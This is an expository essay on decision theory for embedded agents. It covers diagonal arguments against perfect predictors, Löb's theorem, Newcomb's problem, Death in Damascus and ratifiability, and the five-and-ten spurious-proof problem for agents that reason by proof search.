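# Diagonalization and self-reference in decision theory for embedded agents

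## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its model must include the agent itself. People and robots are embedded agents, and so is a program with beliefs about the computer it runs on. Textbook accounts of rational choice mostly treat the agent as standing outside a function that maps actions to outcomes and choosing the action with the best outcome. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, so the agent can have beliefs about it before choosing. Such a belief may mislead the agent, turn out true because the agent holds it, or prompt the agent to do the opposite of what it predicted. Choosing so as to contradict a prediction of the choice is called diagonalization. The name goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor, who showed that no list of infinite sequences is complete by building a sequence that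 differs from every entry.

The best-known model of an agent outside its world is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI sends out actions, receives observations and rewards, and weighs every computable environment that might be producing them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game who never suspects that the game is also simulating the player. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

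*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to improve. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Alexei can compare what the game returns for different buttons, but Emmy will take exactly one action, and it is not obvious what it means for that action to be better than others that never happen.

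An embedded agent's beliefs can also affect the things they describe, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a map. Suppose a cartographer wants to draw the final route of a road that is still being built, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map the cartographer gives them can be accurate, however good the cartographer's skill or data, because the map helps determine where the road goes.

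### The diagonal argument

The map story has an exact counterpart for programs. Suppose that a program P can predict any agent. Given an agent's source code and a description of its situation, P always halts and correctly outputs 0 or 1, according to which of two actions the agent will take. Now write an agent D that contains P as a subroutine. D obtains its own source code (a standard trick lets a program reproduce its own text), runs P on it, waits for the answer, and does the opposite:

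D's action = 1 − P(D).

If P outputs 0, D does 1, and if P outputs 1, D does 0. P is wrong about D in both cases, so no such P exists. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) presents the proof in this form, with an agent who falsifies each prediction about herself, and compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The proof rules out only a predictor that is right about every agent, and most agents are not D. An agent that always does 1, whatever P outputs, is easy to predict. The argument requires an agent that can learn the prediction before it acts and then does the opposite, and it requires the prediction to be a definite 0 or 1. If any of these requirements is relaxed, the argument no longer rules out the predictor.

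P can avoid making a false prediction by never giving an answer. If P simulates D step by step, it reaches the point where D runs P on D, starts simulating that run, and never finishes. D then waits forever for the prediction. *Uncomputability and free will* notes that the contradiction disappears if the predictor fails to halt on the agent that defies it.

A prediction also avoids the diagonal argument if the agent sees it only after acting. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson points out that, by a theorem of complexity theory, predicting an agent's choices may take as much computation as the agent uses to make them. An agent with a deadline may therefore have to act before the prediction is ready. But Aaronson thinks this gives little protection against being predicted by someone else. Alice, with a larger computer, can work out what Bob will do, seal the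 prediction in an envelope, and let Bob open it after he has acted. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because Bob can't react to a prediction he hasn't read.

Finally, the predictor can answer with a probability. Suppose P outputs x, its probability that D does 1, and D responds by doing 1 with probability 1 − x. The two probabilities agree at x = 1/2. Game theory treats rock-paper-scissors the same way. If two players could each foresee the other's throw, there would be a contradiction, but it disappears if each plays every throw with probability 1/3. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, randomize where a fixed answer would be contradictory. The prediction is then correct as a probability, but nobody can use it to tell what D will do.

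People use "diagonalization" loosely, so it helps to distinguish defeating a prediction, preventing one, and acting against one's own belief. If a striker learns which way the goalkeeper expects a penalty to go and shoots the other way, the striker defeats the prediction by making it false. A predictor that must never be wrong cannot give a prediction to an agent that would do the opposite of whatever it hears, so the agent's disposition prevents the prediction and leaves the agent with nothing to defy.

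In an online comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of a chapter of the survey, Vladimir Nesov describes the agent here as a map from predictions to decisions. With two actions, left and right, there are four such maps. If the agent always does the opposite of what is announced, no announcement can be correct. If it always does what is announced, the predictor can choose the agent's action, since either announcement will be correct. If it goes right whatever it hears, the predictor can truthfully announce only "right". Demski and Garrabrant write in their survey that a strong predictor can steer an agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true, but that the agent's own pattern of responses determines which predictions those are.

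An agent can act against its own belief about what it will do without anyone else being involved. A designer can program it to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one. The chicken rule does this for agents that reason by proof. If such an agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If its proofs are sound, it never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proved statement false. These rules are meant to keep the agent from settling its choice in advance, which would affect how it evaluates the alternatives. Most puzzles about embedded agents concern this inward kind of diagonalization, although an outside predictor often triggers it.

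### Löb's theorem

Beliefs about oneself can also fulfil themselves, and for agents that reason by formal proof the central result is a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, abbreviated PA. Write □S for the arithmetical sentence expressing that S has a proof in PA. Then, for every sentence S:

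if PA proves (□S → S), then PA proves S.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional seems weak enough for PA to prove for any sentence. When S is a contradiction, the conditional says that no contradiction is provable, which means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem matters for agents because an agent that acts on proofs can make "if S is provable, then S" true through its own actions. Levine gives the example of FairBot, a program that plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates exactly if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let S be "both cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S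 would be true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof, and both programs cooperate. The theorem applies equally when S is harmful, so a harmful sentence of the same form would become true just as easily.

### Newcomb's problem and three rules for choosing

Predictors entered decision theory through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it with the usual payoffs. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

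| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following evidential decision theory treats each possible act as evidence about the world and picks the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. If the predictor is right with probability α about either choice, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000α dollars, and two-boxing has 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − α). At α = 0.99 that is $990,000 against $11,000. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), conditioning favours one-boxing when the probability of a two-boxing forecast given two-boxing exceeds its probability given one-boxing by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. With the usual payoffs the ratio is 1/1000, so any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

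Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by intervening on it, which means imagining that the act changes while everything it does not cause stays the same. The forecast was made before the act, so the act does not cause it, and the probability m that the million is in the box is the same for both choices. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing 1,000,000m + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

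Updateless decision theory has the agent choose a policy, a complete rule saying what it does after every possible history of observations, and asks which policy is best judged before any observation comes in. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe before the choice, so a policy is just an act or a lottery over acts. Say the agent two-boxes with probability p, and the predictor, who responds to the policy, forecasts two-boxing with probability q(p). The policy is worth

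1,000p + 1,000,000(1 − q(p)).

Let p be the probability that the agent two-boxes and q the probability that the predictor withholds the million. Raising p gains $1,000 per unit of probability and loses $1,000,000 times the rate at which q rises. If q rises faster than 1/1000 throughout, the best policy is to one-box for certain. Conditioning also recommends this, but the agreement depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that forecasts whichever act is more likely leaves the million in place as long as p is below one half. The agent's best policy against it is to two-box just under half the time, which is worth almost $1,000,500.

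*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a small simulation of policy choice in this problem, with different stakes and predictors of varying accuracy. The agent consistently found the best policy, but it was given the full reward structure. The result shows that the calculation can be automated, and is little evidence of how an agent would discover that it faces such a predictor.

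Philosophers still disagree about which advice is right. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, since a one-boxer could also have taken the $1,000, whatever is in the box. Some of them add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, even though the act remains a mistake. Causal theorists also offer a counterexample to conditioning. Suppose an attractive habit and an illness have a common cause, and neither causes the other. The habit is then evidence of the illness, so an agent that decides by conditioning gives up the habit, even though doing so does not improve its health.

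Conditioning and choosing a policy differ more when the agent observes something before it acts. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post from which updateless decision theory grew, works through a case called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. A coin falls, and on heads a predictor asks for the $100. On tails the predictor pays $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the forecast is accurate, paying leaves the agent with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, and refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that has seen heads and updates on it compares $0 with $100 and refuses. Conditioning and intervening both lead to refusal, as the reference entry *updateless decision theory* notes, although an agent following either rule would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay.

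The same gap appears without a superhuman predictor. In a card game from Demski and Garrabrant's survey, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob's probability stays at one half. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob needs only to know this to infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high card. On average, showing low cards costs her 50 cents per game, while never showing a card costs 25 cents.

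Demski and Garrabrant consider the updateless answer elegant but incomplete. Choosing a policy in advance assumes that the agent can foresee every situation from the start, but an agent smaller than its world will encounter possibilities it hadn't considered.

### Hypotheses with and without a place for the choice

All these calculations assumed that the agent knows what would follow from each option. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as input and describes what would follow from it. An embedded agent may well start instead with a third-person hypothesis, which describes the whole world, including the agent's behaviour, and has no input for the agent's choice.

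Take a controller in a greenhouse that can open a vent at noon or leave it shut. A third-person hypothesis gives probabilities to complete courses of events:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Vent open, plants healthy | 0.970 |
| Vent open, plants wilt | 0.020 |
| Vent shut, plants healthy | 0.001 |
| Vent shut, plants wilt | 0.009 |

A first-person hypothesis for the same greenhouse would have two entries, such as "if the vent opens, the plants wilt with probability 2%" and "if it stays shut, they wilt with probability 1%". The obvious way to get such entries from the table is to condition on each action. This gives a wilting probability of 0.020/0.990, about 2%, for the open vent and 0.009/0.010, or 90%, for the shut vent, so the controller opens the vent.

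A working controller always opens the vent. The vent stays shut one time in a hundred because of a short circuit, which also stops the irrigation pump and so kills the plants. If the controller had shut the vent on purpose, the pump would have kept running and only 1% of such days would have ended in wilting. Conditioning on the unlikely action therefore leads to bad decisions even though every figure in the table is correct. The error also persists, because the controller opens the vent to avoid the apparent disaster and so only observes shut vents caused by a short circuit.

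A natural repair is to let the controller check its wiring and condition on finding it sound, but this replaces a misleading number with an undefined one. Given sound wiring, the probability of the shut vent is zero. The conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 when A is an action the agent is certain not to take.

It is hard to keep an agent from becoming certain of its own action. Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should also know what it will do. An agent that isn't logically omniscient won't automatically know this, but it may still work it out. Giving the agent a little doubt about its hardware makes probabilities conditional on the alternative action well defined, but the agent then judges that action by what happens when its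 hardware fails.

Even without a malfunction, learning can go wrong when an agent's own actions count as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts actions and observations together as one sequence, and evaluates an action by conditioning on it. They proved that even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, the predictions never converge to this rule for some sequences of actions. An adversary picks the actions in the proof, and it is an open question whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also found that rescaling the underlying distribution, whose probabilities can sum to less than one, restores learning in every deterministic environment.

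Intervening on the act avoids the division by zero because it does not use the act's probability. But it requires specifying which parts of the world depend on the act, which is already a first-person hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant remark that whoever writes down a decision problem has cut the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". Reasoning about policies instead of acts is no easier in this respect. In Dai's proposal, the agent considers what would follow if its own program returned one output rather than another on a given input. For a deterministic program, all but one of these suppositions are logically false, and Dai leaves their evaluation to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that nobody yet knew how to write.

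## Death in Damascus and predictions that a choice undermines

### The contrary agent

The agent in the diagonal argument defeats a predictor by running the predictor's program and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Philosophers were arguing about a human version of this agent in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else the choice affects. The predictor infers the choice from some information. The person has at least two alternatives, chooses rationally, knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before making it.

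As in the diagonal argument, the person will contradict any prediction that follows from the information, so the information must imply either a wrong prediction or none.

Sealing the forecast in an envelope doesn't help the predictor if the person can reconstruct it. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," Scriven writes. He also thought that switching to statistical forecasts wouldn't help. If the forecast is that the person will pick from the first half of a list r% of the time, the person can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this recipe fails at r = 50, where the forecast comes true, just as the contrary program's response to a probability x left x = 1/2 correct. To defeat every statistical forecast, the person's response has to be discontinuous in r, for example by always picking from the first half when r is 50 or less and never when it is more.

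Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's main argument depends on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the person can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time to calculate, and the person is certain to succeed only with enough time to repeat that calculation. The time each needs depends on how much the other has. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other has, because each must follow the other's reasoning to its end. If the predictor has ten hours and the person five, the predictor finishes and is right. If the person has twelve hours instead, the predictor doesn't finish. Scriven's proof requires both to finish, which is impossible here however much time each has.

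The hidden premise is easy to miss because two similar statements are true. Against any given person, some amount of calculation is enough for the predictor to succeed, and against any given predictor, some amount is enough for the person to avoid being predicted. It doesn't follow that both can have enough against each other. Scriven could instead suppose that the person may calculate for as long as it takes, but then the predictor may do so too, and unless the hidden premise is true, neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson accept only that for every predictor there is some person it can't predict, whereas Scriven wanted to show that there could be a single person whom no predictor could predict.

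Their reply works when the person has to reconstruct the prediction. It doesn't help a predictor that must reveal its answer, because contradicting a revealed answer takes almost no calculation. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* considers a device that acts counter to any prediction revealed to it. Such a device is easy to describe and physically possible, even in a deterministic world. An intelligence that knew every particle's position and momentum still could not correctly tell the device what the device would do. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish between prediction from outside a universe and prediction by a system embedded in it. An outside observer's prediction has no effect on the events, whereas an embedded system's prediction is itself an event that others may react to.

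An agent that predicts its own decision knows the prediction when it decides. *Self Prediction* sets out an older argument that this leads to a regress. Suppose an agent knows all the past circumstances that bear on its decision and infers what it will decide. Having made the prediction is a new circumstance, which might change the decision. The agent may come to know that the prediction won't change the decision, but this knowledge is also new and might itself change the decision, and so on. The regress is a problem for an agent that checks its thoughts one at a time. It doesn't rule out a prediction that stays correct when the agent knows it, and there is such a prediction in Death in Damascus, the best-known puzzle about self-undermining choices.

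### An appointment in Aleppo

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) reprints their version. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. The man knows all this and must decide where to go.

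Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. If he thinks the book is never wrong, p is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. His choice can't change the book, so under causal decision theory he holds that credence fixed while comparing the cities. Going to Aleppo is then worth 1 − p, and staying in Damascus is worth p.

| Credence p in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo if the trip costs 0.2 |
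|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The more confident he is that he will go to one city, the better the other looks. He only wants to live and has no wish to contradict anyone, but like Scriven's contrary person he has reason to do the opposite of what is predicted, and here the prediction is his own. The two cities have equal value when 1 − p = p, so p = 1/2. If making the trip lowers the value of going by 0.2, they have equal value when 0.8 − p = p, so p = 0.4. At these credences, his forecast gives him no reason to do anything different.

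A less reliable book shifts the resting point. Suppose it is right with probability r about either city. In the version with a travel cost, a man certain that he will stay values staying at 1 − r and leaving at r − 0.2. If r is below 0.6, he still prefers to stay. If r is above 0.6, being certain that he will stay again makes him prefer to leave, and at r = 0.9 the resting point is p = 0.375.

An agent following evidential decision theory avoids this problem. It conditions on each choice, and a perfect predictor will be waiting in whichever city the man chooses, so he stays in Damascus and saves the fare. Levinstein and Soares also object in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the traditional solutions are unstable. They propose functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output.

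Causal theorists think the evidential calculation gets its stability by confusing what the man can believe with what he can bring about. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* gives a case with lower stakes. Two boxes have the same contents: $100 each if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 each if it foresaw that you would take the right. Leaning left makes it rational to expect $100, and an evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see into both boxes would consider the payment wasted, since the right box holds the same amount. Similarly, leaning towards Aleppo changes the man's opinion about the appointment book but not the book itself. This is a good reason to hold the prediction fixed, but it doesn't settle which credence about the book he should use, and his credence keeps changing.

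### Ratifiable choices and resting points

Richard Jeffrey proposed testing whether a decision is ratifiable, meaning that the chosen act still has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent expects to have once it has decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey wanted the test to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory, and two-boxing is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable.

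If the man can toss a coin to choose his city, and Death can't foresee how it lands, the toss is ratifiable, because given even odds no other option does better. But the problem can be changed to rule out this solution. Armendt mentions a variant by Paul Weirich in which Death would know if the man used a coin and would come for him wherever he was.

Even when Death does not punish the use of a lottery, the best odds may differ from those at the resting point. Suppose the trip to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 0.2, and Death learns the odds of the lottery but not its result, and goes to Aleppo with the same probability p as the man. The man survives with probability 2p(1 − p) and loses 0.2p on average from the trip, so the lottery is worth 2p(1 − p) − 0.2p. This value peaks at 0.405 when p = 0.45, compared with 0.400 at the resting point, p = 0.4. An updateless agent, which counts the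 effect of its policy on Death's odds, would therefore travel slightly more often than an agent that takes those odds as given.

Other philosophers grade unratifiable options instead of rejecting them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett suppose that the agent does a given act, and on that supposition compare the act's prospects with its rival's. With a perfect predictor and a fare of 0.2, a man who goes to Aleppo gets −0.2 and would have got 1 in Damascus, a shortfall of 1.2. A man who stays in Damascus gets 0 and would have got 0.8 in Aleppo, a shortfall of 0.8. Staying has the smaller shortfall, so their rule favors it. Jack Spencer objects that in some problems the rule forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that, given what taking it reveals, has better prospects than any other.

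Brian Skyrms treated the man's wavering as a process with a destination. The agent evaluates its acts, shifts its credences towards those that look better than its current prospects, revises its opinion of the world to match, and evaluates again. To see how this can go, let the man add k times the difference between the two values to p at each step, so that

new p = p + k(1 − 2p).

If p starts at 0.2 and there is no travel cost, then with k = 0.25 the credences run 0.2, 0.35, 0.425 and approach 1/2 from below. With k = 0.75 they run 0.2, 0.65, 0.425, 0.5375, overshooting 1/2 by less each time. With k = 1 they alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Whether deliberation settles therefore depends on how strongly the agent reacts to its latest credence. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment reaches the resting point in this problem, and that stepwise adjustment does too if the agent's reactions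 weaken suitably over time. In Newcomb's problem, the same process can end with the agent confident that it will take both boxes, because growing confidence in that choice never makes taking one box look better.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. On Armendt's account of this view, an ideally rational agent is at the resting point of deliberation from the start, and the step-by-step story only helps to show that such a point exists. James Joyce arrives at the same point by arguing that before acting, an agent should use all the relevant information it can get without giving anything up. On his view, each round of deliberation supplies more information until the options are tied, and the agent may then pick either one.

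Armendt rejects both requirements. He holds that causal decision theory applies at every moment, using the agent's beliefs at that moment. So an agent that has run out of time can rationally do what looks best then, even if another minute of thought would have changed its mind.

Armendt's main example is Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. At first she expects not to shoot, so she thinks she has no lesion and would hit him, and causal decision theory favours shooting. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational and counts this against the theory. Armendt answers that once Mary expects to shoot, she also expects to miss, and the theory then favours not shooting. Egan's intuition reflects only this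 first change in her beliefs. If she becomes sure she will not shoot, she again has reason to think her aim is good, which favours shooting. She is indifferent when she thinks a hit and a miss are equally likely.

This deals with the charge that causal decision theory ignores what a choice reveals. But it leaves Mary and the man in Damascus with beliefs on which their options tie, which doesn't settle which act to perform. If the man breaks the tie by setting off for Aleppo, he will soon be confident that he is going there and will wish he were staying. Arntzenius counts such regret against an act, but Joyce doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) maintains that an unratifiable act may still be the rational one when the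 alternative that looks better given that act is also unratifiable.

Armendt recommends that anyone who sees where the deliberation is heading should just pick. This is sensible advice for people, who seldom know how they break ties, but it is awkward for an agent that knows its own program. Suppose going to Aleppo lowers the agent's utility by 0.2 and the program always breaks ties in favour of Aleppo. An agent that knows this can't keep its credence that it will go at 0.4, because on reaching the tie it would know that it was going. That credence is accurate only if the agent goes to Aleppo four times in ten, and the tie gives it no reason to prefer those odds to any others.

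### What the agent can choose

Arntzenius answers the complaint about ties by treating the final credences as the decision itself. An agent that ends deliberation with credence 0.4 that it will go to Aleppo and 0.6 that it will go to Damascus has then made a "mixed" decision, and it needs to do nothing further to be rational. Whether this works depends on what can count as an option, which people usually take for granted when they describe decision problems.

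Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, starts from a notion of ability that suits predictable agents. An act is within an agent's power if some possible change in its beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings the act about. A hiker at a junction can go left or right in this sense, because the direction they take depends on their beliefs and desires, while someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think. A deterministic program can also have options, even if an outsider can compute which one it will take. But beliefs mostly aren't under this kind of control. Nobody can come to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia just by deciding to. By that standard, an agent seems to arrive at a resting credence rather than choose it.

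Schwarz proposes three conditions on a list of options. Each option must be made true by some available decision, every available decision must correspond to an option, and no option may entail another. The description of an option must also leave out whatever the agent doesn't know. The man in Damascus can in fact make it true that he goes to the city where Death isn't. If that description were on his list, it would have value 1 and rank above every other option, but he still wouldn't know which city to go to. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, defines options more directly in terms of the agent's beliefs, as the most specific propositions the agent believes it can make true by deciding.

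A description that leaves out everything the agent is unsure of may no longer distinguish one available act from another. Schwarz considers treating options as inner acts, such as trying or deciding, or as probability distributions over acts. He finds neither fully satisfactory, and instead proposes giving the agent primitive "virtual" propositions, one for each decision it can make, that don't explicitly describe anything. For an embedded agent, this keeps the label for a choice separate from any theory of what the choice physically is. The agent still needs beliefs that connect the label with events in the world, such as what is written in Death's appointment book.

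### Probabilities for one's own acts

All the calculations with p assume that a deliberating agent can have a probability for its own next act. Isaac Levi denied this. He held that an agent has no degree of belief about what it will do while it is making up its mind or, in his phrase, that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn also argued that a theory of choice should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. If they are right, the man has no probability p to adjust.

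Their best-known argument uses bets. A common way to measure a credence is to find the most someone would pay for a ticket that wins a prize if the event occurs. Someone who would pay at most $2 for a $3 prize has a credence of 2/3. Suppose the event is the agent's own choice of drink. The agent values tea at $5 and coffee at $4, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $3 if it drinks coffee. If it buys the ticket and drinks coffee, it gets $7 less the price, which beats $5 at any price below $2, so its credence in coffee seems to be 2/3. If the prize is $30, it will pay up to $29, and its credence seems to be 29/30. If the prize is $1, it will pay nothing, and its credence seems to be zero. These figures depend on the prize and on how much the agent prefers tea, not on what it expected to drink.

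According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that a bet may change the probability it is meant to measure, as a thermometer may warm or cool the liquid it is dipped in. The agent can still have had a probability for the act before the bet, just as the liquid had a temperature. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have also defended probabilities for one's own acts. Joyce adds that a deliberating agent that regards itself as free need not match its beliefs about its acts to its prior evidence, because such beliefs can supply evidence for themselves. For example, believing that one will have tea is a fair reason to expect to have it. In Death in Damascus, however, the man's belief that he will go to one city gives him a reason to go to the other, so this freedom doesn't let him settle where to go just by making up his mind.

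The betting argument seems to tell against a method of measurement more than against the credences. A program may simply store a number for its next action and use it in later calculations, whether or not any bet would bring the number out. Levi and Spohn have a better case when they object that such numbers are useless for choosing, since causal decision theory compares acts without needing the probability of either. But in Damascus the number is hard to avoid. Suppose the man thinks the book is right nine times in ten about either city, and gives probability 0.3 to Death's being in Aleppo. Then

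0.3 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p),

and p must be 0.25. To have no probability for his own act, he would have to give up either his estimate of Death's reliability or any definite probability for where Death is. He could do the latter by being uncertain about his own action in a way that no single probability expresses, which is Knightian uncertainty, but he would then need a rule for choosing without one.

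## The five-and-ten problem and proofs an agent finds about itself

The man in Damascus faced a hard choice, because each city looked worse the more he expected to go there. In the five-and-ten problem the choice is trivial. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as it can get. It knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs of what each action yields. Such an agent can end up with the $5 because it has proved, without any mistake, that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger first. (cousin_it is the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, and UDT is updateless decision theory.)

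### How the agent comes to take the five

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs. The world, U, returns the amount of money the agent gets, and the agent, A, returns the bill it takes.

```
U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5

A:  for a long time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),  with x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof turns up with x > y, take 5
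    otherwise take 10
```

The arrow means "if … then" in formal logic. "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is.

The agent takes the ten by default if its search finds no proof, but the search can succeed even though the ten pays more. To see how, let S be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", or (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

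1. Suppose PA proves S and the agent's search reaches the proof. S has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the five.
2. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so "A = 10" is false and the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. This argument uses nothing except the text of the two programs, so PA can carry it out too, and PA proves □S → S.
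5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem usually applies to proofs of any length, but a variant covers proofs of limited length, so a time limit on the agent's proof search doesn't prevent the problem if the limit is long enough.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and S is true. PA can also prove A = 10 → U = 10, which follows directly from the program for U. The two statements about the ten can both be true only because the agent doesn't take it, and together they prove that A ≠ 10.

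More thinking doesn't help, since a longer search still finds the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it pays. A little uncertainty about the situation also doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can apply the same argument to the case where it does.

People seem to be immune to this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may draw strange conclusions about what would be true if they took the $5, such as that they would have to be blind, but these do no harm because they concern the worse bill. The program goes wrong because the strange conclusion it proves is about the better bill.

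### Where the order of the search matters

The program above is slightly contrived, because it takes the five if it finds any proof with x > y and otherwise takes the ten. A less contrived agent would look for a provable value for each bill and take the bill with the higher one. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true values follow from the text of U in a few lines.

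This is a matter of luck. cousin_it considers a world that runs a long, complicated computation before returning the better payoff. A genuine proof has to trace that computation. A spurious proof may be much shorter, because it relies only on the agent not taking the action that leads to the computation. If the computation returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose the right action because of a spurious proof.

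*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) works out exactly when the search order leads the agent to choose badly. The agent has an oracle that tells it whether PA proves any given sentence. For each action, it uses the oracle to go down a list of possible values and stores the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored value. Suppose it takes the ten if there is a tie, and that PA can prove the order in which the actions and values are listed.

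For each bill, the agent stores either the true value or the value at the top of the list. The true value is always provable here. If a false value is also provable, the two together imply that the agent doesn't take that bill. Every value is then provable, including the top one, which the agent reaches first.

Suppose the list for the five starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. The agent always stores 5 for the five. If PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent stores 0 for the ten and takes the five, so A ≠ 10 is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 10, so the agent takes the five. Now suppose both lists start with 0. If PA proves A ≠ 5, the agent stores 0 for the five and at least 0 for the ten, so it takes the ten, and A ≠ 5 is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 5, so the agent takes the ten. If the possible values are 0, 5 and 10, Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that the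 agent takes the five only when its list for the ten starts with 0 and its list for the five starts with something higher.

A designer who doesn't know in advance what the bills will be worth can still avoid the problem by starting every list with the highest possible value. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best result.

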